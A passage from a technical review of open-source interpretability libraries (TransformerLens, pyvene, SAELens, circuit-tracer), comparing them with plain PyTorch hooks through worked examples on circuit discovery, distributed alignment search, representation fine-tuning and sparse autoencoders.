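| `hook_z` | Weighted sum $z$ | text, token, head, 64 |
| `hook_result` | What each head adds to the residual stream | text, token, head, 768 |

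The last one is off by default because, as TransformerLens' *Hooked Transformer Config* explains, it uses a lot of memory in large models.

The method `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns the logits and a cache, which is a dictionary of the activations at every active hook point. A researcher can then look at any head without running the model again. Storing every activation can exhaust memory for larger models or longer texts, so users can cache only chosen hook points and stop the run at a chosen layer.

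The notebook uses the cache for a small experiment on the IOI task. Nanda takes two sentences that differ only in the second subject, with logit differences of 4.28 and −2.74. He copies the residual stream from the first into the second, one layer and one token at a time, which takes about 200 runs. Until layer 7, copying has an effect only at the second subject's token. The information then moves to the final token in layers 7 and 8, where Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads.

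### Patching one head

Head 9.9 is one of the name movers. To replace its output with its output on a different sentence, a researcher using plain hooks first has to find it in the Hugging Face model. According to Modular's *Multi-head attention*, a guide to GPT-2's code, the model merges the 12 heads into an array with 768 columns and passes that array to the output projection, `c_proj`. Each head has 64 columns, so head 9 occupies columns 576 to 639. The code could look like this:

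```python
proj = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj
saved = {}

def save_head(module, args):
    saved["z"] = args[0][:, :, 576:640].clone()

def patch_head(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()
    z[:, :, 576:640] = saved["z"]
    return (z,)

handle = proj.register_forward_pre_hook(save_head)
model(**other)
handle.remove()
handle = proj.register_forward_pre_hook(patch_head)
logits = model(**prompt).logits
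handle.remove()
```

In TransformerLens, the heads have a dimension of their own, so the researcher can select head 9 by its number:

```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(other)

def patch_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 9] = cache[hook.name][:, :, 9]
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", patch_head)])
```

The two programs make the same replacement, the first in 14 lines and the second in 6. A mistake in the first program's column numbers would patch part of another head without producing an error. `run_with_hooks` also removes the hook at the end of the run, though Nanda warns that an error inside a hook can leave it attached. David Bau's `TraceDict` would help less here than it did with causal tracing, because it edits a module's output, but the heads are separate only at the input of `c_proj`.

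Next, suppose the researcher wants to change where head 9.9 looks but leave its values alone. With TransformerLens, this requires a different hook point and a different position for the head number:

```python
def patch_pattern(pattern, hook):
    pattern[:, 9] = cache[hook.name][:, 9]
    return pattern

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern", patch_pattern)])
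```

Module hooks can't access the attention pattern in the Hugging Face model, so the researcher has to replace the attention function with a copy that edits the pattern between the softmax and the multiplication by $V$. Unseal, another open library of hooks for GPT-style models, includes a wrapper around GPT's attention function.

PyTorch hooks alone can produce the same effect. One hook records the head's values as they leave the module that computes queries, keys and values. A second hook multiplies them by the desired pattern and writes the product into columns 576 to 639 of the input to `c_proj`. This works because $z = AV$, but few people would think of it while exploring, and it requires reimplementing part of the model's calculation.

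The TransformerLens examples use the library's original interface. The developers have since deprecated it in favour of a 2026 redesign that wraps Hugging Face models directly.

### Automatic circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which connections to test. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It represents the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream.

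ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time. Removing an edge means that the receiver gets the sender's output from a corrupted sentence, while other nodes keep getting the normal output. The algorithm then compares the reduced graph's predictions with the full model's, using a measure called KL divergence that is zero when the predictions are identical. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current graph and $H'$ the graph without the edge, ACDC discards the edge for good when

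$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

An ordinary transformer makes this awkward because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream. If a researcher subtracts the output of head 8.6 from that stream and adds its corrupted output, all 12 heads in layer 9 receive the change. To test only the edge from 8.6 to 9.9, head 9.9 needs its own copy of the input. For any receiver $v$, that input is

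$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{w\ \text{kept}} a_w + \sum_{w\ \text{removed}} a'_w,$$

where $a_w$ is the output of sender $w$ in the current run and $a'_w$ is its output on the corrupted sentence. TransformerLens has a setting, `use_split_qkv_input`, that creates a separate input for the query, key and value of each head. In GPT-2 Small, that makes 36 copies of the residual stream per layer, so the setting is off by default. Plain hooks could imitate it by recomputing each query, key or value from an altered input and overwriting the right columns, but the researcher would have to manage 432 such inputs across the model.

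Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. One circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this circuit, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the known circuit and covered all five of its component types, but they made up about a quarter of the 262 edges in the team's version of it.

On the IOI task, an eight-minute run on one data-centre graphics card found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. This run treated each head as a single node, without separating queries, keys and values. Some larger experiments took several hours. The eight-minute run missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. It is hard to say whether such extra heads are errors, because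 the circuits found by hand may be incomplete.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed a faster alternative to testing edges one by one. It estimates the effect of each patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, so a few passes can cover every component. *Edge Attribution Patching* applies the idea to edges, and its code is built on TransformerLens.

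### Garcon and short feedback loops

Nanda had used a similar tool, Garcon, before he wrote TransformerLens. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this internal system, which Anthropic's researchers used to study language models. Users attach functions to a model's named "probe points" to save or replace the values there. The code was only about 1,000 lines long, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing infrastructure. Anthropic built Garcon mainly for models too large for one machine. By the end of 2021, its researchers used Garcon for essentially all their interpretability work, even on small models, because the interface was consistent and the servers kept models loaded.

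Nanda credits Garcon as the inspiration for the core features of TransformerLens, though he adopted only its named points and not its remote servers. After leaving Anthropic to do independent research, he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", because good software existed for using and training models but very little for reverse-engineering them. He wanted people outside large companies to be able to enter the field, and argued that many important problems needed only a small model and a free online notebook.

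Neel Nanda designed TransformerLens mainly to shorten the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result. In the project description, he says this should make research "feel like play". He gave a more practical reason in a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. When he doesn't understand a system, he often starts by plotting whatever seems interesting, and he has found this loosely directed exploration his most productive way of working. It's only practical when each plot is quick to make.

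This is one researcher's account of his own habits, and nobody seems to have measured how much faster the library makes a project. But the IOI study fits his argument, because the team used each round of path patching to choose which heads to test next, and found the backup heads through a check that could easily have seemed unnecessary. If every such check had required new code, the team would probably have run fewer.

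### What outsiders gained

Anthropic's researchers had their own tool, Garcon, and didn't need TransformerLens. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that he and his colleagues there had found induction heads in every transformer they examined, up to 13 billion parameters. But Elhage and colleagues describe Garcon's code as closely tied to Anthropic's own models and infrastructure, so outsiders could copy the idea but not use the tool. TransformerLens let outsiders work in a similar way on smaller models. Anthropic has since released open-source tools for tracing circuits, partly to make this research easier for the broader community.

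Wang and colleagues could probably have done the IOI study without the library too. Plain hooks happen to be enough for every step of path patching in GPT-2, because the heads' outputs are available at the input of `c_proj`, and their queries, keys and values at the output of the module that computes them. Redwood Research also had engineers who could build such tools. Conmy and colleagues ran one of their experiments in Redwood's own software, rust_circuit, because their TransformerLens code didn't yet support it. The library therefore mainly saved labour and reduced the risk of error in the IOI study.

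TransformerLens mattered more for the people who built on the IOI study. Redwood Research published the study's code as a "one-time code drop" and recommends that others use TransformerLens, which provides a notebook that repeats much of the analysis in code written for copying into other projects. Since hook points have the same names in every supported model, researchers can often try an experiment on another model by changing only the model name. The IOI circuit has become a standard example, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an outline of it that GPT-5 produced from memory. The circuit is therefore a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits for itself.

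In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak used TransformerLens to study how a four-layer model completes the documentation of Python functions. They proposed a circuit with particular connections between heads, but tested only the set of heads. According to Conmy and colleagues, the pair had no software for editing single connections. Conmy and colleagues later tested the connections (edges) themselves. The full model had an average logit difference of 0.48 in favour of the right variable name, but the proposed circuit of 37 edges scored −1.6, so on average it favoured a wrong name. A circuit of 98 edges that ACDC found scored 0.32.

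Researchers had been unable to get this result with TransformerLens alone. The test became possible when Conmy and colleagues wrote further software on top of the library.

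## Training interventions with pyvene

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads, which are separate units in GPT-2's architecture. But a network can also store a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, each of which can help store other concepts too. Swapping whole neurons between runs then moves the wrong information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), a way to learn the right directions from data. Pyvene, which the same Stanford group released a year later, includes this kind of trained intervention as a standard component.

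### Swapping one direction

DAS is a form of activation patching. Let $b$ be an activation that the model computes for a base input, and $s$ the activation at the same place for a source input. DAS replaces $b$ with

$$b + R^\top(Rs - Rb).$$

The rows of the matrix $R$ are orthonormal directions, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. $Rb$ and $Rs$ measure how far $b$ and $s$ extend along each direction. The formula replaces the base activation's values along these directions with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. If $R$ is the identity matrix, the result is $s$, as in ordinary patching.

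Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It first rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.940\,x_1 - 0.342\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2.$$

It then answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8.

Suppose a researcher believes that $h_1$ stores the first input. The base input (0, 1) gives $b = (-0.342,\ 0.940)$, and the source input (1, 1) gives $s = (0.598,\ 1.282)$. If the researcher were right, copying $h_1$ from the source into the base would have the same effect as changing the first input to 1, and the network would output "true". But the copy produces (0.598, 0.940), which sums to only 1.538, so the network outputs "false".

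Now let $R$ be the single row (0.940, 0.342). Then $Rb = 0$ and $Rs = 1$, which are the first inputs of the base and the source. The formula adds (0.940, 0.342) to $b$, giving (0.598, 1.282). Its coordinates sum to 1.880, and the network outputs "true", the correct answer.

Geiger and colleagues score a hypothesis by the share of swaps that have the predicted effect, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. This network has 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Swapping along $R$ gives the predicted answer for all 16, but copying $h_1$ also gives it for 15, a score of 94%. A hypothesis can therefore score high and still be wrong about what a neuron stores.

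### Learning the directions

In a real network, nobody knows $R$ in advance. The researcher writes a small program that might describe how the network solves its task, and picks one of the program's variables. For any base and source, the program predicts the network's output after a swap of that variable. DAS starts with arbitrary directions, performs the swap, compares the network's output with the prediction and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed.

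The test network receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. The proposed program has two variables, each recording whether one pair is equal. DAS found directions in the first layer that reached 100% accuracy. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached at most 60%, not far above the 50% chance level. These figures are the best of three attempts, measured on the training data.

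A perfect score doesn't show what the directions mean. In a second experiment, DAS found directions in BERT, an older Google language model, that seemed to store whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But the researchers could split these directions almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model had stored the two words separately, and the relation between them was only implicit.

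A flexible search might also produce an effect that the network never uses in practice. Geiger and colleagues checked this on networks with random weights. DAS couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

### The same intervention as a hook

DAS predates pyvene, which appeared in March 2024. Geiger and colleagues published the method in March 2023 with code in a separate repository, and later repeated the matching experiment in pyvene. By May 2023, much the same team had extended the method in *Interpretability at Scale* and applied it to Alpaca, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. The extended version, Boundless DAS, learns the number of directions during training, whereas the original requires the researcher to search for it by hand.

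A hook can express the swap in a few lines. For one direction in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small, it could look like this:

```python
R = orthogonal(torch.nn.Linear(768, 1, bias=False))

def swap(module, args, output):
    b = output[0][:, 3]
    h = output[0].clone()
    h[:, 3] = b + (R(s) - R(b)) @ R.weight
    return (h,) + output[1:]
```

PyTorch's `orthogonal` function keeps the rows of $R$ orthonormal during training. An earlier hook saved `s`, the source activation. Gradients flow through a hook as through any other PyTorch code, so an ordinary training loop can adjust `R`.

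If the function took `b` from the copy `h` instead of the original output, the later line would overwrite a value that PyTorch needs to compute the gradient, and training would stop with an error.

### Interventions as configuration

In pyvene, the user describes the intervention as data. Wu and colleagues give an example that looks for the direction in which GPT-2 stores a country's capital. Rearranged slightly, the code looks like this:

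```python
das = pv.LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "intervention_type": das, "low_rank_dimension": 1,
    "component": "block_output", "layer": 8})
wrapped = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

spain = tokenizer("The capital of Spain is", return_tensors="pt")
italy = tokenizer("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt")
outputs = wrapped(spain, [italy], unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
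```

The configuration specifies a location in the model and a type of intervention, here DAS with one direction. `IntervenableModel` attaches the hooks. The call runs the model on both sentences and swaps the chosen direction at token 3, which is "Spain" in one sentence and "Italy" in the other. The user then computes how far the output is from "Rome" and updates the direction. Other built-in types replace an activation, add to it, set it to zero or record it. Users can define their own type as a short Python class.

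One configuration can hold several interventions, which pyvene applies in parallel or in sequence. In the parallel example, a single run of "The capital of Spain is" receives the activation of "language" from "The language of Spain is" and that of "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is". The sequential example first puts the activation of "language" into the sentence about Italy, then takes the last token's activation from that altered run and puts it into the sentence about Spain. In both cases, "Italian" is among the model's five most likely next words. With plain hooks, the user would have to set up the sequential version's three runs and pass the right activation from each to the next.

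The format also makes interventions easy to share. A single `save` command stores the configuration and any trained parameters, and can upload them to Hugging Face's model hub. Wu and colleagues contrast this with libraries where interventions exist only as code that runs during the experiment. They criticise code written for a single project, including the original DAS repository. Someone who downloads a custom intervention type presumably still needs the Python class that defines it.

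### Locating gender in Pythia-6.9B

Wu and colleagues used pyvene to study where the open language model Pythia-6.9B stores the gender it needs to choose a pronoun. Each prompt was a name followed by "walked because", and the next word was "he" or "she". The names came from a list of 47 typically male names, such as John, and 10 typically female ones, such as Sarah. The model chose the expected pronoun every time.

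The team trained a DAS intervention on a single direction for each layer and token. If that direction encodes gender, copying its value from a sentence about John into one about Sarah should make the model continue with "he". They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the pronoun from the same activations without changing them.

The probe scored 100% almost everywhere, but the trained intervention picked out fewer places. This can happen because information can remain in an activation after the model has finished using it. For example, once the last token has received the gender from the name, the name's residual stream may still contain it. A probe can read the gender there, but changing it no longer affects the pronoun.

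The comparison probably makes the probe look worse than necessary. Pythia-6.9B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can usually separate 57 names even when the labels are arbitrary. A test on names the probe had not seen would have been harder, but Wu and colleagues do not describe one. Their general warning still holds, because a probe's accuracy alone can't establish that the model uses the information.

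A model of this size fits on a single large graphics card, so the experiment did not need pyvene to run a larger model. Wu and colleagues list training across several cards as future work.

### Recurrent models and the step counter

A recurrent network runs the same module at every step of a sequence. PyTorch calls a hook each time its module runs, so a hook meant to change the fourth step changes all the others as well. Wu and colleagues conclude that "a vanilla hook-based approach" fails on every recurrent model, and that all previous libraries share this problem. Pyvene instead keeps a counter for each hook and applies the intervention only when the counter reaches the chosen step.

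The observation about hooks is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Pyvene itself works through hooks, and a user can add the same counter to an ordinary one:

```python
step = 0

def patch_step(module, args, output):
    global step
    step += 1
    if step == 4:
        return new_state
```

At all other steps the function returns nothing, so PyTorch keeps the original output. The user has to reset `step` to zero before each run, and forgetting would cause a silent error. Pyvene handles this bookkeeping, which is useful but doesn't make a new kind of experiment possible.

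A counter isn't enough for some recurrent models. PyTorch's built-in GRU, a common type of recurrent network, processes the whole sequence in one call, so a hook on it runs only once, after the last step. By then, changing the output can't affect the steps. The example in the pyvene paper avoids this by using a GRU from pyvene that exposes its cell, the module that runs at each step. With plain hooks, a user would have to rebuild the network from separate cells.

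### From explanation to fine-tuning

DAS trains an intervention to test a hypothesis about a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, used almost the same formula to make a model better at a task. ReFT stands for representation fine-tuning. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h + R^\top(Wh + c - Rh).$$

LoReFT replaces the source activation with a target, $Wh + c$, computed from $h$ itself. It learns $W$ and $c$ along with $R$. In the hook for DAS, this would mean replacing `R(s)` with the output of a second trainable linear map applied to `b`. LoReFT edits activations at only a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

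LoReFT is usually compared with LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model by learning small additions to its weights. On eight tests of common sense, LLaMA-7B averaged 80.2% accuracy with LoReFT and 74.7% with LoRA, while LoReFT trained about 2 million parameters and LoRA about 56 million. With the newer Llama-3 8B, LoReFT scored 86.6% and LoRA 80.8%, though DoRA, an improved version of LoRA, reached 85.2%. LoReFT did worse than LoRA on four arithmetic tests, scoring 42.6% against 46.9% with LLaMA-7B. The team suspects that an edit to the prompt loses its influence as the model writes a long solution.

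In a test of following instructions, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the answers of a Llama-2 model with LoReFT to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, scored 80.9%. The trained intervention takes up less than a megabyte, so it is easy to share.

*ReFT* introduces pyreft, a training library built on pyvene. According to the paper, existing fine-tuning libraries only supported weight updates and had no flexible way to edit activations at chosen tokens. Pyvene already let users train interventions, choose token positions and save the result. Engineers could have written these features with PyTorch hooks, but pyreft is the clearest example of a tool built on pyvene.

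### Comparing steering methods in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared more than a dozen ways of detecting a concept in a model's activations or steering the model towards it. It used pyvene to carry out the interventions. The comparison covered 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods that learn from examples were given 144 short generated texts per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

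A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
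|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Asking the model to include the concept steered it best. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a single direction for both detecting and steering, came closest among the methods that steer along one direction. The difference in means, the kind of vector Chen and colleagues used for personas, detected concepts very well but steered poorly. The sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had trained without labelled examples, did badly at both.

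Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic and often shallow descriptions of the autoencoders' features partly explain that result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling the features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but remained below prompting. However, they first filtered for features likely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. AxBench's task is harder because the concept is chosen first and the method must then steer towards it.

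Most of the steering methods in AxBench add a vector to the residual stream, which a single PyTorch hook can do. A shared interface makes it easier to run many methods under the same conditions, but AxBench could have been built without pyvene.

### Adoption outside Stanford

DAS, pyvene, ReFT and AxBench share several authors, so their use of one another's code is limited evidence of a wider standard. But other groups also adopted ReFT. *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024), which introduces a dataset of debate arguments, used pyreft with its default settings within months of the library's release. *HEFT* (2025) mentions two later variants of ReFT, one for training across separate devices and one for combining several skills. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (May 2026) still described LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench.

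Mainstream adoption has been uneven. The Adapters library, a Transformers add-on for efficient fine-tuning, added LoReFT and two variants in version 1.0.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of adapters*. The library's developers announced the release in August 2024, four months after the ReFT paper.

Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, PEFT, does not appear to have added ReFT. Hugging Face's *PEFT types* listed 28 supported methods in November 2025, and ReFT was not among them. Hugging Face's August 2026 overview, *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, doesn't mention ReFT either, though it covers only a selection of methods. PEFT does include the IA3 method, which learns to rescale certain activations, so it is no longer quite true that such libraries only change weights.

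## Training and sharing sparse autoencoders with SAELens

Researchers can use DAS to look only for concepts they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher then tries to work out what each one represents. Researchers use SAELens to train SAEs and to load ones that others have published.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

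An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use in *Gemma Scope* (2024), the encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into $M$ feature values $f$, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

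Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and the matching entry of $f$ sets how much of it goes into the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero features, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one.

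In a small example, each activation has two numbers, there are no biases, and the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes the inner product of the activation with each direction. For $x = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, these are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If the encoder kept all three, the decoder would return (2.4, 3.2), which is twice the activation. JumpReLU, the choice of $\sigma$ in Gemma Scope, keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1.8, it keeps only the third value, and the decoder returns 2.0 times (0.6, 0.8), which equals the original activation. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1. The first two features could also rebuild the activation perfectly, but the loss would be 0.2, so training favours the single feature.

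For $x = (2,\ 0.1)$, only the first feature passes the threshold. The reconstruction is (2, 0), and the loss is 0.01 for the error plus 0.1 for the feature. Using the second feature as well would remove the error but add another 0.1 to the loss. An SAE therefore leaves out small details when the penalty for representing them is larger than the error they would remove.

Early SAEs penalised the sum of the feature values instead of their number. With the same $\lambda$, this would change the best value for the third feature in the first example from 2.0 to 1.95, because lowering the value slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs are meant to avoid it.

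### A training run

Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, part of the SAELens documentation, shows how to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of a one-layer language model trained on children's stories. The user specifies the model, the dataset, a TransformerLens hook point and the kind of SAE. Each activation vector has 1,024 numbers, and the SAE has 16,384 features. SAELens streams the text from Hugging Face, runs the model and collects the activations at the hook point. It then trains the SAE for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, about 123 million tokens in total.

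Activations from neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so SAELens shuffles them before training. It fills a buffer, shuffles it, sends half to the trainer, refills the buffer and repeats. It is unclear how much this helps. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports that three unshuffled runs looked slightly better than comparable ones, although worse results had been expected. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in groups of about a million activations and suspected that more thorough shuffling would not help much, but they did not test this.

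During training, SAELens records the reconstruction error, the average number of active features and the number of dead features, which have stopped activating on any input. Raising the sparsity penalty gradually at the start helps prevent dead features. Decode Research estimates that training a decent SAE for a real language model takes a matter of hours on one data-centre graphics card.

Users who want to compare many settings can store the activations on disk and reuse them. This avoids running the language model again but can take a lot of space, though perhaps less than researchers had assumed. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that an SAE can train repeatedly on a much smaller stored set without losing quality, as long as the set is varied enough.

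### Where hooks end and the library begins

Plain PyTorch hooks can collect the activations used for training. Decode Research's *Extending SAELens* shows how to train an SAE on a GPT-2 model that classifies film reviews, which the standard training program doesn't support. The example registers a hook on one layer, saves the output and removes the hook in a `finally` block. SAELens' trainer accepts activations from any source that supplies them in batches.

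The library's contribution starts after that. It supplies the encoder, the loss, the shuffling buffer, the penalty schedule and the checks for dead features, which someone working only with PyTorch would have to write. None of this takes much code, but small choices can ruin a training run, and the best choices have kept changing. SAELens includes seven kinds of SAE and marks three of them as outdated. For JumpReLU, it offers both Google DeepMind's original loss and a later version from Anthropic, with settings that match Anthropic's. People outside the large labs can therefore use those labs' methods without reimplementing them from a paper.

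SAELens also saves each run's settings in `cfg.json`, next to the weights. These settings matter to anyone who uses the SAE later. For example, some SAEs subtract the decoder's bias from the activation before encoding it. Lieberum and colleagues did this during training, then folded the subtraction into the encoder's bias before publishing. A user who subtracted the decoder's bias again would get wrong feature values with no error message. The settings used to load the model matter too, because TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights on loading in ways that preserve its predictions but shift its residual stream. An SAE trained on the shifted activations would receive the wrong input from the original model.

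### Switching off one feature

Decode Research's *SAELens* describes the library's SAEs as standard PyTorch modules that work with any tool for reading activations, including hooks and nnsight. The following code loads an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, and uses a plain hook to switch off feature 300 after layer 12:

```python
name = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical", name)

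def switch_off(module, args):
    h = args[0]
    f = sae.encode(h)
    g = f.clone()
    g[..., 300] = 0
    return (h + sae.decode(g) - sae.decode(f),) + args[1:]

handle = model.model.layers[13].register_forward_pre_hook(switch_off)
logits = model(**tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The input to layer 13 is the output of layer 12, so the hook goes on layer 12. The function adds the difference between the two reconstructions, which changes the residual stream only along the direction of feature 300. Returning `sae.decode(g)` alone would also have removed everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

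SAELens's `HookedSAETransformer` class inserts SAEs into TransformerLens models and manages the hooks. TransformerLens briefly had its own class for this, but Meyer announced its removal in *TransformerLens 2.0* and directed users to SAELens.

### Gemma Scope

The SAE in the code above belongs to Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released in August 2024. The collection contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

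Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. They calculated that storing the activations for up to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing them once. Training a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they built servers that let several training jobs share the same data.

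Downloading a trained SAE involves far less data than training one. The SAE above has 16,384 features and was trained on 4 billion activations of 2,304 numbers each, or about 37 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Its two weight matrices take up about 300 megabytes at the same precision.

Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and others (2025) say they adapted training code originally written by two colleagues. The team accessed Gemma 3's activations with an internal tool called Mishax, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page. Neither release seems to have relied on SAELens for training.

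Google's *Gemma Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* both rely on SAELens for distribution. Their Hugging Face pages list it as the library to use, and the *Gemma Scope 2* page includes code that loads an SAE by name. The files differ slightly from SAELens' own format, since Google stores the settings in `config.json` rather than `cfg.json`, so SAELens presumably converts them. SAELens also lets users write converters for other libraries' files, and Decode Research invites them to contribute the good ones.

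Smaller publishers use the catalogue in the same way. In *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, dams2005 links to separate training code but packages the SAEs for SAELens. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* gives the names needed to load a set of SAEs for Gemma models and identifies each SAE by its TransformerLens hook point.

### Rival training libraries

Several other libraries train SAEs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains Sparsify, which computes activations during training and can train SAEs for many layers at once across several graphics cards. The dictionary_learning library, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, collects activations with nnsight. Overcomplete, by Thomas Fel, began as a toolbox for vision models. OpenMOSS, another open research group, has its own training library and shuffling buffer, but uses TransformerLens-style names for locations, such as `blocks.6.hook_resid_post`.

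Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, introduce a library that covers the whole process and compare it with others by the steps each supports:

| Library | Collects activations | Learns features | Labels features | Measures quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreto | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TransformerLens, nnsight | yes | no | no | no |
| SAELens | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sparsify | no | yes | no | yes |

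Overcomplete also learns features and measures their quality, and it can estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's output. The comparison leaves out dictionary_learning. The "no" for SAELens in the first column is rather strict, because its standard training program collects activations, either through TransformerLens or directly from a Hugging Face model.

Interpreto uses nnsight to access activations and Overcomplete for most of its 15 methods of learning features, so its developers were able to build a complete tool without SAELens. These methods include older techniques, such as principal component analysis, that SAELens does not cover.

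### Circuits made of features

The circuits found by Wang and colleagues and by ACDC consist of attention heads and MLPs. Feature circuits consist of learned features instead, which may be easier to interpret. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open tool that finds feature circuits with a method from Anthropic.

Most of the method's features come from transcoders, a variant of the SAE. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP computes. For a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", circuit-tracer holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The input to each feature then becomes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, and one backward pass gives all the weights exactly. The tool removes the weak connections and displays the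 rest as a graph. The user can set a feature to a new value and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens by default. Its main class extends TransformerLens's model class, so users can apply any TransformerLens intervention to it. Version 0.3.0, from January 2026, added nnsight as an alternative for models that TransformerLens doesn't support. The package description calls the nnsight version experimental, slower and more memory-intensive, but the Gemma 3 transcoders require it.

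The tool does not depend on SAELens. Hanna and colleagues designed it to accept transcoders from any training library, and it has its own file format. For Gemma 2, it uses a converted copy of transcoders from Gemma Scope. These were already available when the project began, and training new ones would have delayed the project and made it more expensive. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, the first release used the Gemma Scope transcoders.

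Earlier open-source software had found feature circuits only in models of up to 2 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues reached 14 billion through circuit-tracer's own engineering, mainly by keeping much of the transcoders' weights on disk until they are needed.

### Could other software have replaced SAELens?

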